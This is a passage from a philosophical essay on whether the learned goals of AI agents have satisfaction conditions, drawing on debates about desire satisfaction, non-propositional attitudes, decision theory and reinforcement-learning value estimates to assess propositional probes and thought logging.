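# Satisfaction Conditions of AI Agents' Goals and Whether Propositional Probes Capture Them

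## Goals as attitudes to propositions

In philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI), having a goal usually means wanting something to be the case. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook, defines a simple goal under the heading *Preference* as a proposition that the agent wants to be true in a final state. A robot with the goal of getting Sam coffee wants to reach a state in which Sam has coffee. Other goals, such as making no mess, require a proposition to be true in every state the robot passes through. In both cases, we can tell whether the robot has met its goal by checking whether the proposition is true in the relevant states.

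Engineers who write such a goal into a robot know which proposition they wrote. Many current AI agents instead acquire their behaviour through training, and no goal is written in their code, though people still describe them as having goals. It is much less clear than the coffee example suggests whether the internal states that steer these agents are attitudes to propositions at all and, if they are, how anyone could tell which propositions.

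### Propositions, contents and attitudes

A proposition is something that can be true or false, for example that the key is in the chest. Propositions differ from sentences because many sentences can express the same proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo's "La terra si muove" and the English "the earth moves". Both express the proposition that the earth moves, which is true if and only if the earth moves. Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. Some think they are structures built out of concepts, and others think they are sets of possible worlds (all the ways things could be in which the proposition holds). On both views a proposition can be true or false, which is the property that matters for goals.

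A propositional attitude is a state, such as belief, desire, hope or fear, directed at a proposition. The attitude and the proposition can vary independently. A state's content is what it represents or is about. If one person believes that it will rain, another hopes that it will and a third fears that it will, their states have the same content, the proposition that it will rain, but differ in attitude.

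People often use such attitudes to predict one another's behavior. Suppose Jay wants to avoid Sally and believes she will be at tonight's party. Anyone who knows this will expect him to stay away. His belief alone would not support the prediction, since he might want to see her, and neither would his desire alone, since he might not know she was going.

### Direction of fit

Beliefs and desires differ in what should change when they don't match the world. If someone believes the key is in the chest but it is in the drawer, the belief is false and should be given up. If they instead want the key to be in the chest, they have made no mistake, and the remedy is to move the key. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A belief, like a statement, is supposed to match the world, but with a desire, as with a command, the world is supposed to be made to match it.

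David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the distinction to a thermostat, about the simplest system it could fit. In a cold room, the thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for it to be 70. Both states concern the same room's temperature, and what the device does with each number makes one a reading and the other a target. Suppose the sensor sticks at 60 when the room is really at 64. The reading is then wrong, and the sensor needs repair. The target of 70 is unmet rather than wrong at either temperature, and the thermostat responds by running the furnace. If the owner turned the dial down to match the room instead, that would replace the goal without meeting it. Chalmers grants that a thermostat may lack propositional attitudes in the ordinary sense, but counts these states as attitudes in a generalized sense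 that does not require a mind.

The meaning of "supposed to" here is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes two proposals about direction of fit. The first is that beliefs ought to conform to the world, and the world ought to conform to desires. The second is that the world tends to cause true beliefs, while desires tend to cause a world that satisfies them. There is no consensus on either proposal. The causal one is easier to apply to machines, because it is odd to say that a room ought to be warm for the thermostat's sake. But many things have regular effects without aiming at them, so a tendency to produce a result seems too weak on its own to make that result a goal.

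### Truth, accuracy and satisfaction

Discussions of these states often involve several kinds of condition that are easy to confuse. A proposition's truth condition is what must be the case for it to be true. The accuracy condition of a belief, a perception or an estimate is what must be the case for it to be correct. A belief is accurate if and only if the proposition believed is true. For an estimate, the size of the error can also matter. A thermostat that registers 60 is wrong if the room is at 61, and much more wrong if the room is at 75.

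A satisfaction condition is what must be the case for a desire or goal to be met. For the thermostat's aim, the condition is that the room is at 70 degrees. When the room is at 60, the proposition *the temperature is 70 degrees* is false, but that does not make the aim false or inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* makes the same distinction, saying that a belief is true or false if its content is, whereas a desire or hope can have true or false content without itself being true or false.

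On the simplest view, a desire's satisfaction condition is the truth condition of the proposition desired, so the desire is satisfied exactly when that proposition is true. *Getting What You Want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown, 2019) calls this the "Satisfaction-is-Truth Principle" and argues against it. The philosopher John Searle uses "conditions of satisfaction" for beliefs as well as desires, according to a review of his *Intentionality* (1984) in the *Review of Metaphysics*. Keeping "satisfaction" for desires and goals helps distinguish being wrong about how things are from failing to get what one is after, since an agent can do either without the other.

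Not every state that carries information has an accuracy condition. Perception is the standard example of a state that does. Someone who looks into a mirror without realising it may seem to see a red fish in front of them when the fish is behind them, and it is natural to call that experience inaccurate. Yet some philosophers attribute the error entirely to the belief that the experience causes. They can point out that a thing may mislead without being inaccurate itself. A car in the driveway can lead a passer-by to conclude, falsely, that the neighbour is home, but the car is not inaccurate. Similarly, a pattern of numbers inside a machine may occur together with some fact often enough for a researcher to rely on it, and mislead the researcher when the pattern occurs without the fact, without being the kind of state that can be correct or incorrect.

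### What researchers can see inside a trained agent

Anyone can read a thermostat's target off its dial. Most current AI agents run on neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through layers of arithmetic. The numbers a network computes internally while processing an input are its activations. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay the same from one input to the next. None of these numbers is labeled as a target.

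Reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, uses a reward function to score an agent's states or actions and alters the agent so that it tends to collect higher scores. The result is a policy, a mapping from situations to actions or to probabilities of actions. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) contrast this with classical planning, an older branch of AI in which a goal is typically a condition that each state of affairs either meets or fails. A planner's goal therefore contains a proposition. A reward function only attaches numbers to experiences, and Abel and Ho ask what a reward of "7" could mean taken alone. A policy is a pattern of responses, so saying that a trained agent "wants" what its reward function scored highly is an interpretation that needs support.

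Researchers use probes and interventions to look for support inside the network. A probe is a small model trained to predict a label from a network's activations. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) gives an example in which a researcher feeds a network sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", records the activations in one layer, and trains a probe on those activations, labeled "true" or "false". The probe never has access to the sentences, so if it sorts new ones correctly, the activations must carry information that separates the true sentences from the false ones, at least in that sample.

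An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations to see how the network's behaviour changes. In Chalmers's view, if strengthening a pattern makes a system talk about cats or seek them out, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats. Interventions and probes complement each other, since a probe can pick up information that the network never uses.

### Propositional interpretability

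Interpretability means explaining what an AI system is doing in terms that people can understand. One branch tries to identify which concepts are active in a network at a given moment. Chalmers argues that researchers also need to explain the system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, which he calls propositional interpretability.

In his main example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, which could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Adding *not* to the list of active concepts would separate those two, but the problem returns with more than one clause. "Kill the weeds and don't kill the humans" uses exactly the same concepts as "kill the humans and don't kill the weeds". They differ in how the concepts combine, which a list leaves out.

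The attitude matters as much as the proposition. A system might represent that a war has broken out because it believes this or because it has that outcome as a goal, and the people in charge of the system would need to respond very differently in each case. Chalmers makes the same point about fairness, distinguishing a system that believes members of some demographic group are often denied loans from one that aims for them to be denied loans. A system might also merely suppose something for the sake of argument. A method that recovered the proposition perfectly but not the attitude could not distinguish a system that predicts disasters from one that plans them.

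The long-term aim of the programme is thought logging. A thought log would list an AI system's propositional attitudes as they change over time. A second system would produce the log from the computational facts about the AI system and relevant facts about its environment. Chalmers gives a miniature log for a chess program. It begins with the goal that the program win this game, followed by a judgement, held with credence 0.8 (a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1), that if it moves its queen to f8 it will win. The last two entries are the goal that it make that move and the action of making it.

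Each attitude in this log has its own condition, and one condition can be met when another is not. Suppose the queen reaches f8 and the program loses. The goal of making the move is satisfied, the goal of winning is not, and the judgement that connected the two was false. Someone who has only the moves of the game can see that the program lost. Someone who also has the log could trace the fault to the judgement about f8 and rule out the explanation that the program was not trying to win.

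No log could be complete, because anything that believes a proposition *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*, so the list would never end. Chalmers suggests restricting the log to attitudes that are active at the time, which a neural network would hold in its activations, and leaving out dormant ones, which it would hold in its weights. Alternatively, the log could include only the most significant attitudes, or answer queries. He would also like it eventually to record the system's reasons for an attitude and the mechanisms responsible for it.

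David Lewis posed an earlier version of this problem in 1974. He imagined being given all the physical facts about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis did not regard this as a real-life task, largely because nobody has that much information about anyone's brain. Researchers can come close to having it for an AI system, and they can also find out what the system would do under different conditions. Chalmers thinks this makes the task easier but does not solve it. In 2025 he knew of no broad and reliable technique for thought logging and expected the work to take decades. He also noted that existing research had paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge, which leaves goals largely unstudied.

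### Two questions about learned agents

Every entry for a goal in a thought log consists of an attitude and a proposition. Before we can trust such an entry, we need to know whether the states that steer a learned agent have satisfaction conditions and, if they do, whether present methods recover them.

The answer to the first question could be no. Ward (2026) argues in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that a state can shape what a system does without representing anything. The heart's contractions reliably distribute oxygen around the body, but it would be strange to say that they tell the blood to distribute it. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle more likely to contract, but on Ward's account it does not represent a command to contract. She calls such states triggers. Training could well produce triggers in an artificial agent, such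 as a tendency to turn left at red walls that did well in training but represents nothing. A value-like disposition is any learned tendency that steers an agent's choices, whether or not it represents anything. Some value-like dispositions may be goals with satisfaction conditions. Others may be triggers, or may rest on estimates, which can be accurate or inaccurate but cannot be satisfied. There may also be attitudes directed at objects rather than propositions, as a person's liking for tea arguably is.

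A probe returns the kind of label it was trained to return, so one trained on propositions will return propositions whatever the underlying state is like. Friedman and Duede doubt that internal methods can settle such questions without a good deal of behavioural evidence. Their main worry concerns belief. A person can accept a claim, treating it as good enough to act on, without believing it, and philosophers tell acceptance from belief by checking whether the attitude shifts when the practical stakes change. Friedman and Duede argue that present probes are too coarse to draw that distinction. For desire, they suspect that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient to settle the question.

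The coffee robot shows how the problem arises for goals. Its goal might be that Sam has coffee, or that the robot itself has delivered coffee to Sam. Both goals lead to the same behaviour on an ordinary morning, so a probe trained on ordinary mornings could fit both equally well. But if Sam makes his own coffee, only the first goal is satisfied.

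## When a desire is satisfied, and attitudes that have no satisfaction condition

Whether Sam's home-made coffee meets the robot's goal depends on which proposition the goal is directed at. This assumes what Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, calls the standard view. On this view, desire is a relation between a person and a proposition, and a desire that *p* is satisfied if *p* is true and frustrated otherwise.

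It follows that only drinking milk will satisfy a desire to drink milk. It also follows that any way of drinking milk will satisfy it, and this second consequence causes most of the problems.

### Rugs, fish and spoiled milk

Jamie says he wants a Persian rug. He has his living room in mind, but for his birthday his mother gives him a Persian rug made to hang on a wall. Jamie now has a Persian rug, but he protests that this isn't what he meant. Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, uses this example in place of an older one from Delia Graff Fara, in which Fiona says she wants to catch a fish but a tiny minnow won't do. Fara called this the problem of underspecification. If Jamie's report of his desire is true and the wall hanging leaves that desire unsatisfied, then the standard view is wrong, because the proposition he said he wanted to be true is true.

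On Farokhi Kakesh's reading, the philosopher David Braun has tried denying each half of this. His first reply distinguishes what people say from what they assert. A teacher who tells her seminar that she wants everyone to arrive on time has literally said something false, since she doesn't want everyone in the world to arrive. But she asserts that she wants her students to be on time, which is true. Likewise, Jamie might say something false, that he wants a Persian rug, while asserting something true, that he wants one for his living room.

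Grant and Phillips-Brown test this idea by asking which speakers would have to take back what they said. Brigitte lives just outside the city limits of Paris and tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. If someone points out where her home is, she has to concede that she doesn't live in Paris. The seminar teacher would have to make a similar concession. But if Millie says that she wants to drink milk, and someone objects that she really wants fresh milk, she has nothing to take back. She can want milk and also want fresh milk, so her report was incomplete but not false.

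Braun's other reply is that the wall hanging does satisfy a desire of Jamie's, though it doesn't satisfy Jamie. Having a Persian rug is a necessary step towards having one in the living room, so once Jamie has thought about it he wants both. The gift satisfies only the first desire, and we mistake Jamie's disappointment for the failure of both. Farokhi Kakesh objects that feelings are a poor guide to whether a desire has been satisfied. A fan's desire that her team win the World Cup is satisfied if the team wins, even if she never hears about it, and a blindfolded person who wants chocolate cake can feel satisfied by something that only tastes like it. Both examples seem right, but I doubt they undermine Braun's reply, because he mentions Jamie's feelings only to explain why people misjudge the case.

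William Lycan, another philosopher, disagrees. He grants that Jamie's desire is satisfied in a "semantic" sense as soon as the proposition is true, but he thinks nobody cares about that sense. For him, what matters is whether Jamie has got what he wants in the ordinary sense, and Jamie hasn't. At this point, each side is mostly relying on its own intuitions about the case.

### What Millie is disposed to do

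Grant and Phillips-Brown try to settle the matter without relying on intuitions about when people get what they want. In their example, Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and wants some milk, but she knows that the only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. Nothing prevents her from drinking it, yet she doesn't.

Their argument assumes that if an agent has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the worlds where *p* is true, she is disposed to do what she believes will bring *p* about. Suppose Millie has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the worlds where she drinks milk. She believes that drinking the spoiled milk would count as drinking milk, so she should be disposed to drink it. She isn't, so she has no desire that is satisfied in exactly those worlds, even though she does want to drink milk.

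The principle needs the word "exactly". Suppose Millie's desire is satisfied in all and only the worlds where she drinks fresh milk. If "exactly" were replaced with "only", the principle would also apply to the proposition that she drinks fresh milk or sprains her ankle, because that proposition is true in every world where her desire is satisfied. It would then predict that she is disposed to make the proposition true, if need be by spraining her ankle. If "exactly" were replaced with "all", the principle would apply to the proposition that she drinks fresh milk and poisons her mother, and would predict that she is disposed to do both.

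An obvious response is that Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk but, as often happens, other desires hold her back, such as not wanting to be sick. Portia, similarly, wants a Porsche for its speed and her friends' envy but doesn't buy one because it would bankrupt her. Grant and Phillips-Brown reply that Millie, unlike Portia, isn't torn, because spoiled milk has none of the features she likes in milk. They add a case with no competing desire. Trina wants a tree planted in her yard by the end of the day to block the view of her neighbour's full-size plastic replica of Michelangelo's *David*, but the only trees she can get are bonsais. She wouldn't care if someone offered to plant one for her, at no cost and out of her way. Since she is indifferent, no contrary desire explains why she makes no effort to get one planted.

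A person can work to be remembered after death while knowing that they won't be around to feel anything about it. They are disposed to bring about the thing they want. This answers another possible objection, that agents are disposed to make themselves feel satisfied and the argument confuses this with satisfying a desire.

I think Braun can still reply that Millie's desire to drink milk is only a desire for a necessary step towards drinking fresh milk, and that wanting a step disposes us to take it only when it would lead to what we want it for. Any milk would then satisfy Millie's desire, but she would have no disposition to drink the spoiled milk, so the principle would be false for derived desires of this sort. The drawback is that we could no longer use the satisfaction conditions of such desires to predict what the agent will do, which is much of the reason for wanting to know them.

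If the argument works, satisfaction conditions are what Grant and Phillips-Brown call "ways-specific". Millie's desire is still satisfied by the truth of some proposition, perhaps that she drinks fresh milk, but not by the truth of the one in her report. Drinking fresh milk entails drinking milk, but wanting something doesn't always mean wanting whatever it entails, since a person who wants to die quickly may not want to die.

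Farokhi Kakesh defends the standard view by distinguishing two readings of Jamie's report. On the first, he wants it to be true that he has a Persian rug, no matter which. On the second, he wants a particular rug or a particular type of rug. The wall hanging would satisfy his desire only on the first reading, and the context shows that this reading is false. So the proposition that Jamie really wanted has not come true, and the standard view gives the right answer. This is a fair point about what Jamie meant, but accepting it means accepting most of what Fara wanted to show, because the words of the report no longer fix the satisfaction condition. The defence also fits awkwardly with a conversation that Farokhi Kakesh imagines, in which Jamie is asked about a stolen rug. He answers that it would then be true that he has a Persian rug, but that he doesn't want a stolen one. He is then asked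 about a rug that gives his family a fatal skin disease, and such questions could go on indefinitely.

The same questions arise for the robot. "The robot wants Sam to have coffee" may be a correct description of its goal and still leave open whether cold coffee would do, or coffee that the robot has taken from someone else's desk. What the robot is disposed to do in those cases is evidence about the goal's satisfaction condition.

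### When the desire goes away

Tom wants to eat later, but then loses the desire. On the standard view, his earlier desire is satisfied if he eats anyway to avoid offending his host, and frustrated if he goes to bed without eating. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley think both verdicts are plainly wrong. Tom's desire seems to be one of those that Derek Parfit described as "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". He wanted to eat later, assuming he would still want to.

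McDaniel and Bradley conclude that a desire can be cancelled, which leaves it neither satisfied nor frustrated, much as a bet is off when the match is abandoned. They propose that every desire involves two propositions, what the person wants and a condition that must hold for the desire to be satisfied or frustrated. In Tom's case the condition is that he still has the desire. They acknowledge that this makes the analysis more complicated, because the desire mentioned in the condition is itself conditional on his still having it. Other philosophers have instead tried making the condition part of the desired proposition.

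Shaw thinks that none of this is needed, because the puzzle arises from switching between several meanings of "satisfied". To say that Tom's desire is satisfied may mean that what he desired is true, that his state of desiring has a true content, as a true belief does, or that the desire has come to its normal end. Hunger normally ends when eating triggers the bodily mechanisms that make people feel they have had enough. A pill that erased the desire to eat would end it without satisfying it. Wittgenstein made a similar point against Bertrand Russell: if a punch in the stomach takes away my appetite for an apple, it doesn't follow that I wanted the punch. Conversely, an insatiable eater is eating, as desired, but the desire doesn't go away.

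When Tom eats to please his host, the proposition that he eats is true, but his desire has already ended, so it cannot come to its normal end. People who deny that his desire was satisfied are right about how it ended, and the standard view is right that the proposition is true. If he goes to bed instead, the proposition is false and the desire did not end in the normal way either, so it is unsatisfied in both senses. Anyone who still hesitates to call it frustrated may be thinking of a feeling of frustration, which Tom doesn't have. In that case, Shaw suggests, we can replace "frustrated" with "not satisfied" in the standard view without losing anything.

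This works well for hunger and thirst, where biology gives some idea of how the desire normally ends, but it is harder to apply to wanting to be a poet. Farokhi Kakesh therefore uses only two notions, whether the content is true and whether the person feels satisfied, and accepts the consequences. Suppose Jane wanted as a girl to become an actress, but outgrew the wish, forgot it and never became one. Her childhood desire is frustrated, although Jane is not. This is consistent, but it means that a desire's satisfaction condition can be met or unmet long after the desire has stopped influencing anything. For a learned agent, whether the world has come to match a goal it once had is therefore a separate question from whether that goal still guides its behavior.

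### When is love satisfied?

Jamie, Millie and Tom all have desires that something could satisfy, however badly they describe what that is. Some attitudes don't seem to have a satisfaction condition. Grzankowski (2013), in *Non-Propositional Attitudes*, gives the examples of Indiana Jones fearing snakes, Antony loving Cleopatra and John liking the colour red. These states are about things, just as beliefs and desires are, but Grzankowski thinks it is misplaced to ask when, for example, John's love for Bill is true, accurate or satisfied.

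John probably wants Bill to be happy and to love him back, and those desires can be satisfied or not. But satisfying them doesn't end or complete his love for Bill. Similarly, someone who likes red may have wanted the wall painted red and may be pleased when it is, but their liking for red has no condition that any amount of red paint could satisfy.

Grzankowski explains the difference by separating an attitude's object from its content. The object is whatever the person fears, likes or believes. Content, in his usage, is what allows an attitude to be true, accurate or satisfied, which is narrower than the usage in which content is what a state is about. An attitude can have an object without having content in this narrower sense. By his test, an attitude is propositional if, whenever someone has it towards *p*, the truth of *p* would make things as the person believes, hopes or wants them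 to be. Hoping that the meeting ends early passes, because if it did, things would be as the person hopes.

By this test, an attitude can be directed at a proposition without being a propositional attitude. Suppose someone likes the proposition that two is prime. The proposition is true, but its truth doesn't make things the way that person likes them to be. It makes no more sense to ask whether this liking is satisfied than to ask whether a liking for John is.

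Philosophers have often assumed otherwise, partly because of a 1956 paper by W. V. Quine. "I want a sloop" can mean that I want a certain sloop, or that I want "relief from slooplessness" and any sloop will do. The logic Quine favoured had no good way to express the second meaning without a full sentence after "want", so he expanded it to "I want that I have a sloop". Once we do this for wanting, it is tempting to do it for every attitude. Linguists have since developed ways to analyse such sentences without the expansion.

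Attitudes towards things that don't exist also raise a puzzle. If Jones fears Sally, his fear looks like a relation between him and Sally. But people fear ghosts, and Jones's fear would affect his behaviour in the same way if Sally were imaginary and there were no one for him to be related to. Propositions seem to help, because a proposition about Sally could exist whether or not she does, but Grzankowski's solution doesn't need them. He holds that to fear Sally is to stand in a certain relation to a *representation* of Sally, a mental item more like a word than a sentence. Jones still fears Sally, not the representation. This would allow an agent to have a representation of red, and to use it in the way characteristic of liking, without having any representation of the form "such-and-such is red".

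Others go further and argue that desire itself is often not propositional. *Advantages of Propositionalism* (Sinhababu, 2015) replies to several of them. Michelle Montague regards liking as the basic positive attitude, on which desire depends, and thinks that a person may just like chocolate or Marmite. Paul Thagard argues that animals desire food but not *that they have food*, since many of them show no sign of being able to represent themselves or abstract relations such as causation. If human hunger is like animal hunger, this applies to people as well. Talbot Brewer objects even to translating a desire to do something into a desire that something be the case. He might want to go fishing because of the trout, the mountains, or the pleasure of wading in cold streams, but the proposition that he goes fishing is the same each time.

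### Whether the proposition is always there

Sinhababu defends propositionalism, the view that attitudes like desire have propositional contents even when we name only an object. In one example, Jenny wants Johnny Depp as a lover, and Charles, a cannibal, wants to eat him. If desires are directed at objects, Jenny and Charles desire the same thing, which seems absurd. Propositionalism avoids this result because the proposition that Jenny has Depp as a lover differs from the proposition that Charles eats him.

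Sinhababu also argues that the object of a desire cannot by itself explain what people do. Jenny desires chocolate, a diamond necklace and a goldfish. She will try to eat the chocolate, wear the necklace and keep the goldfish in her aquarium, but the objects alone don't explain why she won't try to wear the chocolate. Likewise, the dog Rover desires both the meat and Lassie, but he doesn't mate with the meat. Sinhababu takes "Jenny wants chocolate" to be shorthand that relies on the listener to fill in the verb. He has no general formula for filling it in, and can say only that desiring something is desiring that some state of affairs involving it obtain.

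Sinhababu argues, against Thagard, that a dog such as Rover can have a desire with propositional content without being able to recognise himself in a mirror. Whatever makes Rover try to eat the meat, rather than put it in another dog's mouth, is part of what makes his desire a desire that he eat it. Schiller's *Acts of Desire* argues on different grounds that an agent can desire that something be so without combining the object and the property in thought. Sinhababu's account of what gives a desire its content is broad enough that a good deal of simple behaviour would be enough to give a desire propositional content.

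The opponent could instead build the verb into the attitude, so that Jenny has one attitude of desiring-to-eat, directed at chocolate, and another of desiring-to-wear, directed at the necklace. Sinhababu replies that we would then need a separate attitude for every way of dealing with things, and could no longer explain what these attitudes have in common, which is that they are all desires. Everyone in this debate already accepts propositions as the contents of beliefs, so using them for desires adds nothing to the theory.

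Sinhababu extends the argument to fear and liking. A man with an inborn fear of snakes grows more frightened as a snake gets nearer, but not when it coils into the shape of the second letter of his name. To explain this, we have to mention some relations to snakes and leave out others, so perhaps he fears *being near* snakes. Sinhababu also suggests that a person likes *y*, such as riding a motorcycle down the highway, if and only if sensing or imagining that *y* gives them pleasure.

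Grzankowski answers in *Limits of Propositionalism* by conceding that all desires may well be propositional if the role of desire is to motivate people and determine when they are satisfied. He cites grammatical evidence for this, noting that "Sally will want a car tomorrow" can mean that tomorrow she will start wanting a car, or that she will want to *have a car tomorrow*. The second meaning suggests an unspoken "to have". He argues instead from liking, loving, fearing and hating. He accepts that these have propositional forms too, since a person can like Sally and also like that Sally is in town, but he claims that we need both the propositional and the non-propositional forms. This answers many of Sinhababu's examples, which show that some explanations need propositions but not that every explanation does.

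Suppose Jenny and Charles both *like* Depp. Grzankowski sees nothing wrong with concluding that they like the same thing, though there may be another sense in which they don't. Such attitudes also seem to explain behaviour. I want my brother to be happy because I love him. Sam and I both want to be far away from Jones, I because I fear him and Sam because he dislikes him. It isn't clear that the explanation about my brother also needs some fact about him that I love.

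Grzankowski then tries to show that translating these attitudes into propositions will always go wrong. Sally can want a sloop without wanting any particular sloop. But if Jones loves a woman, on a particular occasion, then there is some woman he loves, and we can ask which one. Sentences with a "that" clause are different, because Jones can fear that a disease will kill him without having a particular disease in mind. So if "Jones fears a disease" really meant "Jones fears that a disease will…", it ought to have a reading on which there is no particular disease, and according to Grzankowski it has none. The argument rests on judgements about English sentences, and Sinhababu had already said that the question is psychological and shouldn't be decided by evidence from language.

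A propositionalist can give up translating sentences and claim only that a person's likes and fears depend on their propositional attitudes. Grzankowski objects that this makes some explanations circular. A man who is always afraid that small, leashed, toothless dogs will harm him might explain this by saying that he has a fear of dogs. This sounds informative, but if his fear of dogs simply consists in fearing that dogs will harm him, he has repeated the fear instead of explaining it. I am only partly persuaded. A standing fear that dogs in general will harm him might explain why he is afraid today that *this* dog will, just as a general rule can explain its instances. The objection is stronger when the general fear itself is what needs explaining.

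Even if Sinhababu is right about liking, it isn't obvious that liking has a satisfaction condition. On his analysis, liking motorcycle rides is a readiness to be pleased when one senses or imagines riding a motorcycle. We need a proposition to say what would please the person, but unlike a desire to be out riding, this readiness isn't unmet while the motorcycle is in the garage. Still, his argument about wearing chocolate shows that we can predict very little about what an agent will do from knowing that it likes red, unless we also know whether it approaches, collects or just looks at what it likes.

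### Preferring one proposition to another

Comparative preferences need separate treatment, because here nobody has to dispute that the objects are propositions. In the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, an agent ranks propositions by their desirability, written *des*:

des(*p*) = Σ P(*w* | *p*) U(*w*), summing over all possible worlds *w*

U(*w*), the utility of a world, represents how good the agent considers that world. P(*w* | *p*) is the probability that *w* is the actual world, given that *p* is true. The desirability of *p* is therefore the average utility of the worlds in which *p* is true, weighted by how likely each world is given *p*.

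Suppose Millie's evening can go in only four ways, and that she is either in a kitchen that probably has milk or in one that is probably bare. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What happens | Utility | Probability, stocked kitchen | Probability, bare kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| She drinks fresh milk | 10 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| She drinks spoiled milk | −20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| She drinks water | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
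| She drinks nothing | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

In both kitchens, if she drinks milk there is a 0.9 chance that it is fresh (0.54 out of 0.60, or 0.18 out of 0.20). The desirability of the proposition that she drinks milk is therefore 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. Water has a desirability of 4 and drinking nothing has 0, so she ranks milk above water and water above nothing.

If the chance that the milk is spoiled is *q*, the formula gives drinking it a desirability of 10 − 30*q*. Water is more desirable than milk once *q* passes 0.2. When she is certain that the milk is spoiled, the desirability of drinking it is −20, so she leaves it alone. We can explain what she does without dividing the ways of drinking milk into those that satisfy her and those that don't.

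Now suppose she drinks water. Her ranking places this below milk and above nothing, but it doesn't determine whether her preference has been satisfied. We can't use zero utility as the cut-off, because we chose where to put zero. Subtracting 5 from every utility would move water from 4 to −1 and leave all her preferences unchanged.

We could say instead that only the best outcome, here fresh milk, satisfies her. But if we add hot chocolate to the options, with a utility of 12, fresh milk no longer satisfies her, even though she compares milk with water just as before. Some rankings also have no best outcome, so someone who always prefers more money to less could never be satisfied.

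A more interesting candidate for the cut-off is her expected utility, so that any outcome better than she expected counts as satisfying. Her expected utility is 5.0 in the stocked kitchen (5.4 − 1.2 + 0.8 + 0) and 2.2 in the bare one (1.8 − 0.4 + 0.8 + 0). Water, at 4, is below the cut-off in the stocked kitchen and above it in the bare one, even though her utilities and her ranking of the three drinks are the same in both. This cut-off depends on what she thinks is likely, so an agent could satisfy its preferences by becoming more pessimistic.

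Getting the higher-ranked option amounts to satisfaction only when the person also wants it, and a ranking doesn't contain that information. Someone who would rather have a cold than pneumonia gets the option they prefer if they catch a cold, but nothing they wanted has come about. Similarly, getting milk doesn't satisfy someone who prefers milk to water unless they also want milk.

An agent can have a threshold as well as a ranking. If Millie's rule were to take the first drink worth at least 4 and then stop, water would satisfy her. But the rule is separate from her utilities, since somebody with the same utilities could follow a different rule or none. So attitudes can have propositions as their objects and still set no point at which they are satisfied. The same is true of the utilities that researchers fit to language models' choices, which by themselves show only how the options compare.

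### Five states that could steer an agent

Suppose a trained agent in a maze comes to a red wall, turns left and ends up at a red chest. Any of the following states might have caused this behavior.

| State | What it could be here | When it is satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Desire that *p* | It wants it to be the case that it has opened the red chest | When *p* is true, in one of the ways that count |
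| Liking an object | It likes red | Never, and never unsatisfied either |
| Inclination to an action | It is inclined to turn left | When it performs the action |
| Comparative ranking | It ranks reaching a red chest above reaching a blue one | At no point, unless something else sets a threshold |
| Bare habit | Red walls set off left turns | The question doesn't arise |

An inclination to an action is close to a desire that *p*. Sinhababu would say that an inclination to turn left is a desire that the agent turns left, while Brewer would resist restating it as a desire with a proposition as its content. On either view, the inclination has a satisfaction condition, which concerns what the agent does and not where it ends up. If an agent is merely inclined to turn left, turning left satisfies the inclination even if the chest is gone.

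The inclination represents the action, but the habit is one of Ward's triggers and represents nothing. Both could produce the same movements in every maze the agent has seen.

These states can also occur together and cause one another. In Grzankowski's view, loving someone leads to many particular desires about them. Similarly, an agent that likes red might come to want a particular red key now and a particular red chest later. Those desires would have satisfaction conditions, but the liking that explains why the agent keeps forming them would not.

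## Reward, value estimates and policies: which can be accurate and which can be satisfied

Suppose reinforcement learning produced the agent that turns left at the red wall. A reinforcement-learning system has only a few parts, and each has an exact definition. We can therefore ask whether each part can be accurate or inaccurate, whether it can be satisfied, or whether neither question makes sense for it.

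### The parts

At each step of training, the agent is in a state *s*, takes an action according to its policy, receives a reward *r* according to the reward function, and arrives in a new state *s*′.

An action may earn nothing until much later, so many agents also learn about the value of a state:

V(*s*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …] = E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ]

Here *r*₀ is the reward for the step that leaves *s*, *r*₁ is the reward for the next step, and so on, with the agent following a given policy throughout. E is the expectation, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a survey for philosophers, uses coffee to explain how value differs from reward. Grinding the beans isn't rewarding, but it has a high value because it leads to drinking the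 coffee, which is.

Nobody tells the agent what V is, so it has to keep an estimate, *v*. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method, corrects the estimate after every step by means of the prediction error:

δ = *r* + γ*v*(*s*′) − *v*(*s*)

The first two terms together give a new estimate of the value of *s*, made one step later, after the agent has received one actual reward. The last term is the old estimate. If the new estimate is higher, the agent raises *v*(*s*) by a fraction of the difference. Haas compares this to a forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday when asked on Monday, but only 60% on Tuesday. The forecaster can then lower her Monday forecast for similar weeks without waiting for Saturday.

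### A chain of two states

Suppose state A leads to state B, and B leads to the end of the episode. Leaving A earns a reward of 0, leaving B earns 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The true values are V(B) = 1 and V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If an agent estimates V(B) correctly but estimates V(A) as 0.5, its prediction error when it moves from A to B is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is the amount by which it underestimated V(A).

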